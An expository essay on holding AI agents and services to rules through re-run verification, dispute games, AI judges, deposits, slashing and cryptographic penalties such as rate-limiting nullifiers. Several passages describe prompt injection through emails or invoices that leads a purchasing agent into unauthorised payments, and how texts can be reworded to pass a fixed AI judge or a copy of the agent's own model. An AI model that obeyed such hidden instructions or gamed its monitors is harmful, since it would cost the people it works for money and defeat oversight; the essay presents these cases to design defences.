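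- *TAO* (2025) measures a separate threshold for each operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication, because some operations accumulate more rounding error than others.
- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, wants to prove ordinary rounded inference rather than a whole-number version, and reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models.

Finding no errors in Song's blocks doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. If the blocks were independent trials, that rate could be as high as about 1.6 in a million. A reply that involved 10,000 blocks might then wrongly fail up to 1.6% of the time, which is too often for an automatic penalty.

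A tolerance also gives a dishonest firm some freedom. When suppliers 14 and 15 nearly tie, either choice passes the check, so the firm can always pick the one that pays it a commission. The evidence on outright model substitution is more reassuring. Shang and colleagues tested nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models and found that the cheaper the substitute was relative to the contracted model, the stronger the signal from re-running, so the substitutions that save the most money are the easiest to detect.

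### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In the arrangement that needs the least computation, nobody proves or re-runs anything by default. The firm publishes its result, which stands unless somebody disputes it within a challenge window. Suppose a challenger re-runs a computation of 1,048,576 steps and gets a different answer. A referee could repeat every step, but that is too much computation for a smart contract, and the firm and the challenger can spare the referee nearly all of it.

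Both parties keep a fingerprint of the computer's memory after every step. They agree on the first fingerprint but disagree on the last. In each round, they compare fingerprints halfway through the disputed stretch. If the fingerprints match, there is an error in the second half; if not, there is one in the first half. They then repeat the comparison within that half.

| Round | Compare after step | Result | Steps still in dispute |
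|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | match | 1 |

The parties now agree on the memory after step 699,999 and disagree on it after step 700,000. The referee runs that one step to see who is right. It needs only the few values the step uses and Merkle proofs that those values belong to the agreed memory. One honest challenger is enough to defeat a false result.

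The blockchain systems Truebit and Arbitrum apply this procedure to ordinary programs. *Verde* (2025) extends it to AI models and fixes the order of every addition so that honest parties get identical fingerprints. *TAO* instead allows small differences between results. It narrows the dispute to one operation, where the referee checks whether the difference is within the mathematical limit for rounding errors. When that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether the difference looks normal, so the outcome depends on the committee's honesty. *TAO* can also split the disputed stretch into more than two parts in each round. With 32 parts, 1,048,576 steps would take four rounds instead of 20, although each round requires more fingerprints.

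Deadlines have to be set carefully. If each party has an hour to answer in each of 20 rounds, a dispute can last 40 hours. A party that stops answering has to lose, because otherwise a cheat could stall forever, but under that rule an honest firm would also lose if its connection failed for an afternoon. The firm must also publish the inputs, because nobody can re-run a computation from its fingerprint. And if the window for challenging a result closes on Monday night, a manufacturer whose staff return on Tuesday will miss it unless a program has been re-running results in the meantime.

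### An AI model as judge

None of these checks can detect whether a letter helps a fraudster. For rules that depend on what a text means, the parties can commit in advance to an AI model as judge. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026) describes such a system from the company Gensyn. The parties agree on a model and its settings and publish a hash of them on a shared ledger. The model runs on software that gives identical results on different machines, and the system publishes the model's verdict. Anyone can then re-run the model and challenge the verdict if their result differs.

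A challenge succeeds only if it shows that the agreed judge would have ruled differently, so it cannot correct a mistake that the judge itself made.

How often AI judges are wrong depends on the task, and when breaches are rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. The most reliable AI reader in Dai and colleagues' experiment caught about half the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Fraud in letters may be easier or harder to spot, but suppose a judge had the same error rates. Given 1,000 letters, ten of which helped with a fraud, it would flag about five of the ten and about 50 innocent letters. If penalties were automatic, more than nine in ten would fall on honest parties. The same judge would be useful for choosing which 55 letters a person should read, though it would miss about half the frauds.

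Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If half of each judge's misses are breaches that all three miss, the vote misses about 5.8%, and if all three always miss the same breaches, it misses 10%. The worst choice of judge is another copy of the agent's model. An email with hidden instructions that caused the agent to pay a stranger may well cause the copy to classify the payment as proper.

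*GaleStorm™* (Young, Teske and Thornton) proposes diversity rules for panels of AI auditors in medical billing and digital finance. The auditors may share no weights or training data with the system they audit, no organisation may supply more than two of them, and their designs must differ by some minimum amount. The proposal includes no tests of whether these rules make the auditors' mistakes independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the rule against shared training data would be hard to meet in full.

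If the judge is fixed in advance, public, and always gives the same verdict on the same text, a fraudster can reword his letter until it passes and only then send it. To prevent this, the parties could publish the rule but keep the judge's instructions secret, publishing only a commitment to them until after the weekend. They could also draw the judge at random from a large panel once the letter is written. Young and colleagues keep the audit policy secret inside trusted hardware, which means trusting the hardware instead.

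### Who checks when nobody cheats?

Re-running and challenge windows both need someone to do the checking, and success undermines the reason to do it. Suppose a check costs $k$, a checker earns a bounty $b$ for each breach it finds, and a share $q$ of results are false. Checking pays only if

$$q\,b > k.$$

If a check costs $1 and the bounty for finding a false result is $500, at least one result in 500 has to be false for checkers to break even. When the threat of a penalty pushes cheating below that rate, checkers stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

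In the simplest model, where neither side can bind itself in advance, the cheating rate settles at $k/b$, or 0.2% here. Raising the operator's penalty without raising the bounty does not lower that rate; it only lets checkers check less often before cheating becomes attractive. A larger bounty or a cheaper check reduces cheating, but never to zero. In simulations, Young and colleagues found that markets relying on bounties alone went through cycles in which fraud fell, challengers left, and fraud returned.

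Their remedy is to pay for checking whether or not it finds anything. A party with a lasting interest, such as an insurer, checks permanently, and all participants pay modest subscription fees to cover the costs. For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer could pay an outside firm to re-run 1% of the model's decisions every weekend. The chance of detecting a breach then stays the same even when the operator behaves well.

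However, a paid checker can be lazy. If the software firm is almost always honest, a checker that approves everything without looking is almost always right and collects the same fee. The manufacturer can test for this by planting errors, which are results from a cheaper model that it slips into the batch for the checker to find. A checker that re-runs only half its batch has about one chance in a thousand of finding all ten planted errors.

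Rewards for finding planted errors can also replace the fixed fee. If one result in 100 contains a planted error and finding it earns $200, a check that costs $1 earns $2 on average, even when the operator never cheats. The manufacturer still pays for checking, but it pays only the checkers that do it.

The plants have to look real. The software firm signs its genuine results, so the checker must receive the batch without signatures, or it could identify the plants. The manufacturer should also commit to the list of plants before sending the batch. Otherwise the manufacturer could claim the firm's deposit by passing off a plant as a real breach, or a bribed employee could dismiss a real breach as a plant. If several checkers work on one batch, each should publish a commitment to its answers before any are revealed, so that nobody can earn the reward by copying.

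## How can a deposit be forfeited without a judge?

The software firm loses no money just because someone finds a $900 payment order. The manufacturer could sue, but a lawsuit might take a year and cost more than it recovers. If the firm has locked money in a smart contract beforehand, the contract can take that money as soon as somebody submits valid evidence.

### The life of one deposit

Suppose the firm locks $10,000 in the contract on Friday afternoon. It would probably use a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, because most cryptocurrencies can lose a tenth of their value over a weekend. The firm cannot withdraw the tokens before Wednesday, because if it could withdraw them on Monday night, the manufacturer's staff might find the contract empty on Tuesday morning.

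The contract also has to define what counts as proof of a breach. For the $500 limit, it stores the agent's public key, the hash of the manufacturer's grant and the number 500. It accepts a payment order as proof if the order has the agent's valid signature, cites that grant and is for more than $500. Every computer that runs this test gets the same answer, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion unless someone holds a key that can change the contract.

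Some evidence stays hidden until there is a dispute. Corn, Rožman and Podržaj (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiable Claims*, built contracts for a customer who wants quotes for a 3D-printing job without showing bidders the design. The customer publishes the hash $c$ of the design file $w$, along with a claim about the file, such as how much material the job needs. If the chosen printing firm disputes the claim, the customer has to reveal the file, and the contract checks whether

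$$H(w)=c \quad\text{and}\quad P(w,c)=1,$$

where $P$ tests the claim. There are four possible outcomes: the claim is true, the file does not match the hash, the file matches but the claim is false, or the customer reveals nothing before the deadline.

Corn and colleagues treat silence as a separate outcome because an honest customer may prefer to lose the job and keep the design secret. A deposit contract, however, must take at least as much money for silence as for a proven breach, because otherwise every guilty operator would stay silent.

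The $900 order needs no reply period, because nothing the firm could add would change the amount. But the firm needs time to reply under the rule that it must produce a signed approval for any payment above $300. Once the manufacturer submits a $400 order, the firm has 24 hours to produce the approval. If it does not, anyone can trigger the contract to take the deposit. The accuser should also put up a small sum, perhaps $50, and lose it if the firm produces the approval. Otherwise a competitor could challenge every order just to see the approvals. Corn and colleagues warn of the same abuse, in which a printing firm starts a dispute only to obtain the design.

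The reply period must also be long enough for a firm to upload its evidence to the ledger. For a 6.41-megabyte design file, Corn and colleagues project that a fully contested dispute would cost $49,660 and take up to 57 hours on Ethereum, but would cost $19.73 and take 13 minutes on the opBNB network. A payment order is a tiny fraction of that size. But if the evidence were the agent's complete message history, an honest firm with a 24-hour deadline on Ethereum could lose its deposit while still uploading its defence.

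### Who should receive the money?

Giving the deposit to whoever proves the breach would pay for the checking, but the firm could then accuse itself. As soon as it expected someone to find the $900 order, it could submit the order as proof from a second account, or ask a friend to, and collect its own $10,000.

Write $D$ for the deposit and $\beta$ for the share that goes to the accuser. A firm that gets its accusation in first loses only

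$$(1-\beta)D.$$

The firm knows about its breach before anyone else, so it can usually be the first to report it and collect the accuser's share of its own deposit. It then loses only the rest of the deposit, so that amount has to be large enough to deter a breach. If the accuser receives the whole deposit, the firm loses nothing, however large the deposit is.

A very small reward makes it easier for the firm to bribe an outside checker to stay silent. Suppose the reward is $500 and a checker finds the order. The firm stands to lose $10,000, so any bribe between $500 and $10,000 leaves both better off. A larger reward narrows that range but reduces what the firm loses by accusing itself. Bribery is still risky for the firm, because the checker can take the money and report the breach from another account. A second checker with a copy of the order would also have to be paid off.

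Paying the whole deposit to the manufacturer compensates it for a breach, but also gives it a reason to cause one. A dishonest manufacturer could hide an instruction in an invoice, lead the agent to sign an order for $501, and collect the $10,000 deposit.

Some designs avoid these incentives by burning part of the deposit, either by destroying the tokens or by sending them to an address that nobody controls. For the $900 payment, the contract could give $500 to the accuser and $900 to the manufacturer, and burn the other $8,600. A firm that accused itself would still lose $9,500. But nobody can return burned money after a mistake. The contract could hold the money for a month before burning it, to allow an appeal, but somebody would then have to judge the appeal.

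Someone could also steal the accuser's reward. New submissions to a public ledger are usually visible to everyone before the network records them, so a thief could copy the $900 order, pay a higher fee to go first and claim the $500. To prevent this, the accuser first submits a commitment to both the evidence and the accuser's account number, and reveals the order only after the ledger has recorded the commitment.

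### Penalties built into joint computations

Cryptographers have studied automatic penalties mostly for secure computation, which the manufacturer and the firm could use to count payments to unlisted suppliers. If the firm learns the count first and dislikes it, it can disconnect before the manufacturer learns anything. No two-party protocol can prevent this for every kind of computation.

*How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) showed how to make disconnecting expensive. Its building block is a "claim-or-refund" deposit, which takes only two Bitcoin transactions. The receiver gets the money if it publishes a certain piece of data before a deadline. Otherwise, the money goes back to the sender.

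With deposits of $1,000, the two companies could use it as follows.

1. The joint computation splits the count into two shares, one for each company. Neither share reveals anything alone. Each company also receives commitments to both shares, so nobody can publish a false one.
2. The manufacturer deposits $1,000, which the firm can claim by publishing both shares before Monday evening.
3. The firm deposits $1,000, which the manufacturer can claim by publishing its own share before Monday noon.
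4. The manufacturer publishes its share and takes the firm's $1,000. The firm can now work out the count.
5. To get even, the firm has to publish its share as well and take the manufacturer's $1,000.

If the firm disappears after step 4, the manufacturer gets both deposits. If the manufacturer never publishes its share, both companies get their deposits back and neither learns the count. The protocol guarantees that an honest party never pays a penalty, and that anyone who quits after learning the result compensates each party who did not learn it.

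The guarantee covers only quitting, and larger groups have to lock up more money and, in some designs, wait longer. According to Nakai and Shinagawa's *Constant-Round Linear-Broadcast Secure Computation with Penalties* (2022), the deposit and the number of rounds in Bentov and Kumaresan's protocol both grow in proportion to the number of parties. Nakai and Shinagawa's own protocol keeps the number of rounds fixed, but its deposit grows with the square of the number of parties.

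Proving that someone cheated during the computation is harder than showing that someone quit. Under Aumann and Lindell's standard, the manufacturer may catch the firm with a rigged copy of the computation, but it can't convince an outsider, because the manufacturer could have invented the exchange. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling out Cheaters* added a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. Having the firm sign every message isn't enough, because the firm could stop answering when it learns which copy the manufacturer wants to inspect, and publishing the signed messages might reveal the manufacturer's supplier list.

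The solution is a signed version of oblivious transfer. The firm enters its answers to both possible inspections, and the manufacturer receives only the answer it chose, with the firm's signature on both the answer and the choice. The firm does not learn which answer the manufacturer received, so it has to decide whether to cheat before it knows whether the inspection will expose it. The protocol guarantees that detected cheating produces a valid certificate, that nobody can forge one against an honest party, and that the certificate does not reveal the honest party's input.

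Public proof reduces how often inspections have to succeed. Asharov and Orlandi show that honesty pays if the chance of detection satisfies

$$\varepsilon > \frac{U_c-U_h}{U_c-U_f},$$

where $U_c$, $U_h$ and $U_f$ are the values of successful cheating, honesty and getting caught. Suppose cheating gains the firm $10,000 over honesty. If only the manufacturer finds out, the firm loses $2,000 of future business, so the chance of detection has to exceed 83%. If every customer can check the certificate and the firm loses $40,000, 20% is enough. When the manufacturer inspects all but one copy of the computation, the first case requires seven copies and the second only two.

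Certificates have since become very small. Hong, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, reduced them to 354 bytes.

A bad reputation matters little to a company that can return under another name, so *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) requires a deposit from every party. In earlier designs, the judge had to repeat the whole computation to check a certificate, which would be far too expensive for a smart contract. In the 2022 design, the parties sign commitments to their intermediate states, so the contract needs to recompute only one message. An interactive search like the one for disputed AI outputs can reduce that to a single operation.

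If an honest party detects cheating, the contract burns the cheater's deposit, and an honest party's deposit is safe from false accusations. With three parties and no cheating, the contract uses about 533,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures fees, or roughly 25 times as much as a simple transfer. The deposit does not make detection more likely, and a cheater who escapes inspection still gets the money back.

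### What has happened on Ethereum

Ethereum has the longest large-scale record of automatic forfeiture. Its validators, computers that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them, have had deposits at risk since December 2020. A validator loses part of its deposit for signing two different blocks for the same time slot, casting two conflicting votes, or casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, in effect trying to change history. In each case the evidence is two contradictory statements signed with the same key, so nobody has to establish what the operator intended or any fact about the outside world.

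*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) gives the formal guarantee, called accountable safety. If the network confirms conflicting histories, cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of violators, with a negligible chance of wrongly identifying an honest validator as one.

eth2book's *Part 2*, from Benjamin Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, explains how slashing works. Someone includes the two signed statements in a block. The network checks them, takes a first penalty, begins to remove the validator and locks the rest of its deposit for about 36 days. Halfway through, it takes a second penalty of

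$$\min\left(B,\ \frac{3SB}{T}\right),$$

where $B$ is the validator's balance, $S$ is the total balance of validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days, and $T$ is the total balance of all active validators. If the violators hold 1% of the total, each loses another 3% of its balance. If they hold a third, each loses everything. An isolated violation is probably a fault, while a mass violation may be an attack. A firm that ran purchasing agents for 1,000 manufacturers could face a similar scale, with a light penalty for one excessive payment and a heavy one if 300 agents made the same payment on the same night.

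Ethereum burns the penalties and pays a much smaller reward to the validator that puts the evidence into a block. The code allows a separate reward for whoever finds the evidence, but the network does not use it, because the validator assembling the block could easily claim the report as its own. Volunteers have still found violations quickly. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports that about 81% of slashings came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence.

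That study counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for blocks. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* gives 414 by February 2024. Cryptonewz (2025) reported in September that 39 validators had lost money in one incident, and put the total at fewer than 500, out of more than 1.2 million active validators. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, apparently about the same incident, gives a total of 525. On either count, slashing has affected well under 0.1% of validators.

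Almost all of these cases were mistakes. According to eth2book, operators had typically run the same key on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed, and both machines signed. The guide reports one exception, an attack on a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators. Consensys, which runs validators for customers, attributes all 414 cases it counts to operational error "as far as we know", but this appears to overlook the relay attack.

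The attack also shows that a fixed deposit can matter little when the gain from an attack is much larger. US prosecutors, who pursued the people they held responsible, put the proceeds of the April 2023 attack at about $25 million. At the time, the first penalty was at most 1 ether, worth less than $2,000, and the validator's whole deposit of 32 ether was worth less than $60,000.

The scarcity of attacks is weak evidence that deposits deter cheating, because most validators may never have had a profitable way to cheat, and someone who holds a lot of ether has other reasons not to damage the network. The record is more informative about false alarms. Nearly everyone who lost money had made a mistake rather than attacked anything, even though the evidence against them was accurate. A software firm that keeps a backup copy of the purchasing agent could make the same mistake if the two copies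 signed different orders with the same serial number. Ethereum can be lenient about isolated errors. In the September 2025 incident, a validator with 2,020 ether lost about 0.3 ether, or 0.015% of its stake.

### Deposits behind AI services

A wrong answer from an AI model does not prove cheating by itself, as two conflicting signed votes do. EigenAI comes closest because its re-runs are exact, so a signed answer that differs from a correct re-run is evidence of cheating. VeriLLM instead relies on checkers who re-run a sample of the work. In both designs, a provider that fails a check can lose part of its stake. EigenLayer, the restaking system EigenAI builds on, has allowed services to slash deposits since April 2025. The penalty is therefore technically possible, but no AI service has had time to build a record like Ethereum's.

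Agent registries are further from imposing automatic penalties. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, gives each agent a public identity and a place to record customer feedback and the results of outside checks. Validators who have put up a stake can perform those checks, but the standard leaves slashing to the separate services that run the checks. A favourable entry therefore does not mean that anyone would lose money if it were false.

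*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes a whole economy of agents in which every contract has a reward, a penalty and a program that checks the result. An agent's test results limit the total penalties it can have outstanding, but the damage it can do may be much greater than that limit. An agent that hands work to another remains liable for it. The design excludes any task whose result a program cannot check.

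In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents put up stakes and write their own working rules as smart contracts. Software can freeze suspicious work automatically, but people judge violations, and the sanctions fall on each agent's human owner. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) adds slashing (forfeiture of stakes) and sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court run through a blockchain organisation. The paper illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border settlement, so it offers no evidence of how such a court would rule in practice.

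A compute bond, which is still a proposal, would apply the same idea to the use of AI chips. A company renting a large cluster would deposit money and forfeit it if, for example, it trained a model above an agreed size. The company's signature on the rental agreement does not show what it trained, so the contract would depend on a report from the data centre or the chips.

### When the contract needs an outside fact

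A smart contract can check a signature, but it can't verify events outside the blockchain on its own. If forfeiture depends on whether the bank paid $900, whether the bearings arrived or whether the software firm secretly owns supplier 15, an outside source has to supply that information. Blockchain developers call that source an oracle, and the contract's dependence on it the oracle problem.

The contract could rely on the bank's signed receipts, which is cheap and works well while both companies trust the bank. But the bank could cost the firm $10,000 by signing one false receipt, or let a guilty firm keep its deposit by withholding a true one. A judge could at least question the bank, while the contract has to accept any receipt the bank signs.

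Using several reporters reduces reliance on any one of them, but as with AI judges, this works only if they make different mistakes. The manufacturer would have to pay all of them, and if they all copy the same bank statement, an error in it misleads them all.

Reporters can also put up their own deposits, which they lose if a later vote overturns their report, but this makes the voters the judges. If buying enough votes to decide any dispute costs $1 million, the system can't safely protect 200 deposits of $10,000, because someone who could win them all at once would gain $2 million. Voting also takes time, and voters who are paid for siding with the majority have a reason to guess how others will vote instead of checking the report.

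Cryptography can make a report harder to forge. Some protocols let a customer prove what a bank's website sent over an encrypted connection, so the manufacturer could not submit an invented statement. The proof would still pass if the bank's own records were wrong.

It is often simpler to change the rule so that the contract needs no outside fact. If signing an order above $500 is itself a breach, the signed order is enough proof, whether or not the bank paid. This rule covers fewer cases, because an employee of the firm could log in to the bank and pay $900 without using the agent, leaving no signed order. To prevent that, the manufacturer would need the bank to refuse all payments without a signed order.

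The manufacturer could also keep its money on the ledger and pay suppliers from there, if they accept such payments. The contract would then have a direct record of every payment, but it could refuse any above $500, leaving little for a deposit to deter. Deposits are more useful where a program can prove a breach afterwards but cannot block it, as when the agent gives away more than its daily allowance by signing separate grants for two helpers at different banks.

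For questions such as whether $480 was a fair price for the bearings, the two companies can name an arbitrator and have the contract follow her signed decision. The penalty is then mediated, with the fees, delays and possible bias of any arbitration. The deposit still helps, because the manufacturer does not have to collect from a firm that has moved its money or closed.

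## How can breaking a rule expose a secret or end access?

Under a deposit contract, the software firm loses its money only after somebody finds and submits evidence of a breach. Cryptographers have also designed systems, originally for digital money, in which breaking the rule reveals a number that the violator wanted to keep secret.

### Coins that identify whoever spends them twice

A digital coin is a piece of data with a bank's signature on it, so its owner can copy it and spend it in two shops. Shops could prevent this by checking every coin with the bank during the sale, but that is expensive. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes coins that shops can accept without contacting the bank. A customer stays anonymous unless she spends the same coin twice, which reveals her account number.

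The coin hides the account number in pairs of numbers. Suppose Alice's account number is 0110 in binary. She picks a random number, 1011, and compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither 1011 nor 1101 alone reveals anything about the account number, but comparing them in the same way gives 0110. A coin contains many such pairs in sealed form, each made with its own random number.

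1. When Alice pays, the shop sends her a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each pair.
2. Alice opens the first number of a pair if its digit is 1 and the second if it is 0.
3. The shop checks these numbers against the sealed coin and later sends them to the bank.

If Alice spends the coin again at another shop, the second shop's random string will almost certainly differ from the first shop's. With 20 pairs, the chance that the two strings match is about one in a million. Wherever they differ, the bank gets both numbers of a pair and can work out Alice's account.

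The bank also has to make sure that Alice put her real account number in the coin, without seeing the coin. So she prepares 40 sealed pairs, and the bank opens 20 at random and signs the other 20 unseen. To be sure of staying hidden, Alice would need to falsify 20 pairs and have the bank open none of them. The chance of that is about one in 138 billion.

Chaum and colleagues also addressed two ways to abuse the basic scheme. In the first, Alice gives a dishonest second shopkeeper a copy of her answers to the first shop, and both shops send the bank identical data. The bank would know that one shop was lying but not which, and it could not trace Alice. To prevent this, every shop gets its own fixed string, which differs from the others in many places. In the second, the bank frames Alice by inventing a second payment, which it can do because it knows her account number. The improved version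 has Alice put fresh secret numbers in every pair and sign their fingerprints. The bank sees these secrets for only half of the pairs when it issues the coin, and a second payment reveals at least one more. The bank can therefore prove that she spent the coin twice by producing secrets from more than half of the pairs.

This gives the bank only a name. The bank still has to recover the money from Alice, so the penalty is mediated. For the penalty to be automatic, the breach has to reveal something others can use immediately.

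### A secret on a line

A protocol called Rate-Limiting Nullifier exposes a user's secret key if they exceed its rate limit, and anyone can then use the key to take their deposit. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The user picks a slope of 17, which gives the line

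$$y = 42 + 17x \pmod{97}.$$

Each message determines a value of $x$, and the user has to reveal the matching $y$. If the first message gives $x=5$, then $42+85=127$, which leaves a remainder of 30. The point (5, 30) does not reveal the secret, because every number from 0 to 96 could be the secret on some line through it. A second message with $x=9$ gives $42+153=195$, which leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone with the points (5, 30) and (9, 1) can now calculate

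$$\text{slope}=\frac{1-30}{9-5}=\frac{-29}{4}=\frac{68}{4}=17,\qquad \text{secret}=30-17\times5=-55=42 \pmod{97}.$$

Here −29 becomes 68 and −55 becomes 42 because adding 97 does not change the remainder. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits, so nobody can try every possible secret.

One line allows one message. For higher limits, Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN* describes numbered slots, each with its own line through the same secret. The purchasing agent would have 20 slots a day. For secret $k$, date $d$ and slot $j$, each payment order carries

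$$a=H(k,d,j),\qquad x=H(\text{order}),\qquad y=k+ax,\qquad N=H(a).$$

The tag $N$, called a nullifier, is the same whenever the agent reuses a slot. A zero-knowledge proof shows that $k$ is a registered secret, that $j$ is between 0 and 19, and that the agent calculated $y$ and $N$ correctly. The proof does not reveal the secret or the slot.

No slot is left for a 21st payment. The agent cannot produce a valid proof for slot 20, and if it reuses slot 7, the repeated tag shows that the two points lie on the same line. Resending the same order after a lost connection is harmless because it produces the same point. For the same reason, each order must name the bank that will pay it. Otherwise the agent could give one order to two banks, much as Alice could give one set of answers to two shops.

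If a single bank handles every payment, it can count to 20 and refuse the next one. A February draft from the IRTF (2026), a research body linked to the IETF, takes this approach to anonymous credits for online services. The issuer checks a tag each time a customer spends credits and blocks any reuse, so the scheme doesn't need to expose anyone's key.

Exposure is more useful when several parties accept payments and compare records later. Numbered slots let an agent use two banks without dividing its daily allowance between them. Either bank can accept any of the day's 20 payments, and if the agent uses the same slot at both, the key is exposed when they compare records on Tuesday. But by then the agent could have spent an extra $30,000 over the weekend, so a $10,000 deposit would be too small.

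Some networks already use the protocol to limit spam. According to Vac's *Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN)*, the messaging network Waku uses it to limit how often anonymous users can send messages. Status Network's *Rate Limiting Nullifiers (RLN) Explained* lists daily quotas ranging from 6 free transactions for new users to more than 432,000 for users with the best reputations. Status also makes its 128 highest-ranked users responsible for catching violations, since two points on a line expose a violator's secret only if someone combines them.

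### Prepaid AI use without a name

AI companies usually require an email address or a bank card, which links every prompt to a person. In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin proposed in *ZK API Usage Credits* letting customers pay in advance and then use a language model anonymously. Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, and Crapis works on AI at the Ethereum Foundation.

A customer deposits $D$ in a smart contract together with the hash of a secret $k$. She numbers her requests from 0, and each number works like a slot, with its own line through $k$. Because the cost of a reply is unknown beforehand, each request sets aside a maximum price, $C_{\max}$, and the provider signs a refund for whatever it does not use. If $R$ is the total of her refunds so far, she can make request $i$ only if she proves that

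$$(i+1)\,C_{\max}\le D+R.$$

With a $100 deposit and a maximum charge of 50 cents per request, the deposit alone covers 200 requests. If replies cost 20 cents each, refunds raise that to 498 requests. A customer who uses the same number for two different requests exposes her secret $k$, and anyone who submits it to the contract can claim her deposit.

Readers discussing *ZK API Usage Credits* raised a problem with this. The provider collects its money only occasionally, because a ledger transaction for every request would be too slow and expensive. A customer could make nine requests, reuse a number on purpose and claim her own deposit from another account before the provider has been paid. One reader suggested holding claimed deposits for a while so that the provider could collect its share first. The software firm could similarly recover its deposit by accusing itself, but here the deposit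 also pays for the service.

The proposal includes a second deposit for breaches that arithmetic cannot detect, such as asking the model for instructions to build a weapon. If the provider decides that a prompt breaks its policy, it can have this deposit burned but cannot keep the money. The ledger records each burning, so outsiders can see how often the provider burns deposits and any evidence it posts. Crapis and Buterin do not explain how the contract finds the right deposit to burn, since the provider gives it only the request's tag, which is designed to hide whose deposit it is.

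Anonymity also has limits. Readers pointed out that the initial deposit is public, and that the timing and length of replies can link requests to each other. Buterin answered that even if a provider linked 80% of a person's requests, the other 20% would stay anonymous. A developer has built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but it leaves out the rate limit and the exposure of the key, so it doesn't test the penalty.

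### Signatures that leak their own key

Breaking a rule sometimes means signing two statements that cannot both be true. Poettering and Stebila designed signatures for this case (*Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, 2015). Each statement has a subject, such as "log entry 12", and a message, such as the entry's fingerprint. Anyone who obtains signatures on two different messages for the same subject can calculate the signing key.

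The scheme uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, such as 77 = 7 × 11. Modulo 77, 2 and 9 are both square roots of 4, because 2² = 4 and 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. The difference between these roots is 7, one of the secret primes. When the public number has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from that number alone, but anyone who has two such roots can compute them immediately.

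A signature opens one of two such roots for each of the 160 binary digits in a fingerprint of the message. If the signer signs a different message for the same subject, the fingerprint changes, so the second signature opens the other root for at least one digit. The pairs of numbers in Alice's coin work in much the same way.

Poettering and Stebila had certificate authorities in mind. A government might order an authority to issue a second certificate for a website, so that the government can impersonate the site and read a suspect's messages. With these signatures, the suspect could combine the two certificates and issue any certificate he liked. The authority could tell a judge that obeying the order would destroy its business, a stronger argument than a possible loss of reputation. The software firm could likewise tell a customer who asked for a backdated record that signing it would expose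 the firm's key.

The first version produced signatures of about 20 kilobytes and took a third of a second to sign. In *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (2015), Ruffing, Kate and Schröder made a version about a hundred times faster and linked the exposed key to a Bitcoin deposit. They stress that the key has to be worth something, because otherwise its owner has no reason to protect it.

In one version, the software firm would lock up a $10,000 deposit until Wednesday. Before then, spending the money requires both the firm's key and the manufacturer's. If the firm signs two versions of log entry 12, the manufacturer can calculate the firm's key and use both keys to take the deposit. The firm cannot get the money back early by breaking the rule itself, because it lacks the manufacturer's key. Ruffing and colleagues add about four hours to the deadline so that a claim made at the last moment can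 still go through.

The exposed key should unlock only something that belongs to the firm. It must not also control the manufacturer's bank account, or a breach by the firm would let strangers spend the manufacturer's money. Once the key is public, anyone can sign a $900 order with it, so the firm could claim that a stranger forged the real one. To rule that out, the bank or another witness must record the genuine order before the key leaks.

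Babylon, a network that lets people put up bitcoin as a deposit to help secure other blockchains, uses similar signatures. According to Babylon Labs' *EOTS Manager*, an operator must commit in advance to a random number for each round of voting. If it votes for two different blocks in the same round, it must use that number twice, which exposes its key and leads to the loss of the deposits backing the operator.

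These designs all detect either a contradiction or a use beyond a fixed count. A single $900 order breaks the $500 limit but exposes no key, because it contradicts nothing and uses only one slot. Rules that need judgement are even harder to enforce this way. The designs suit the limit of 20 payments a day and the ban on keeping two logs, but the other limits still need a bank that refuses payments or a contract that checks submitted orders.

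### Keys that are risky to lend

A provider may approve only one person to use a powerful AI model, but she could pass her access key to a friend. *Digital Signets* (Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, 1996) describes a way to discourage people from sharing keys to software, films and other digital content. Each key works only together with something the holder wants to keep private, such as her credit card number, so she would have to reveal that number to let someone else use her key.

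A subscriber who wants to share access without revealing her card number could calculate the final decryption key herself and send only that. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for functions that expand the short secret into a very long key that nobody can compress. With such a function, she must either reveal her card number or send about as much data as the original broadcaster does.

Giving the issuer a card number is itself risky, and later work used other collateral. In *Traitor Deterring Schemes*, Kiayias and Tang (2015) propose encryption whose users first hand over private information. If several users combine their keys to build an illegal decoder, anyone who receives it can recover the private information of at least one of them. The paper suggests Bitcoin as the collateral.

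The rate-limit protocol has much the same effect without additional mechanisms. In Crapis and Buterin's design, a user who shares her secret with a friend also enables him to take her deposit. He could also use up her credit, or accidentally repeat a request number and expose the secret to everyone.

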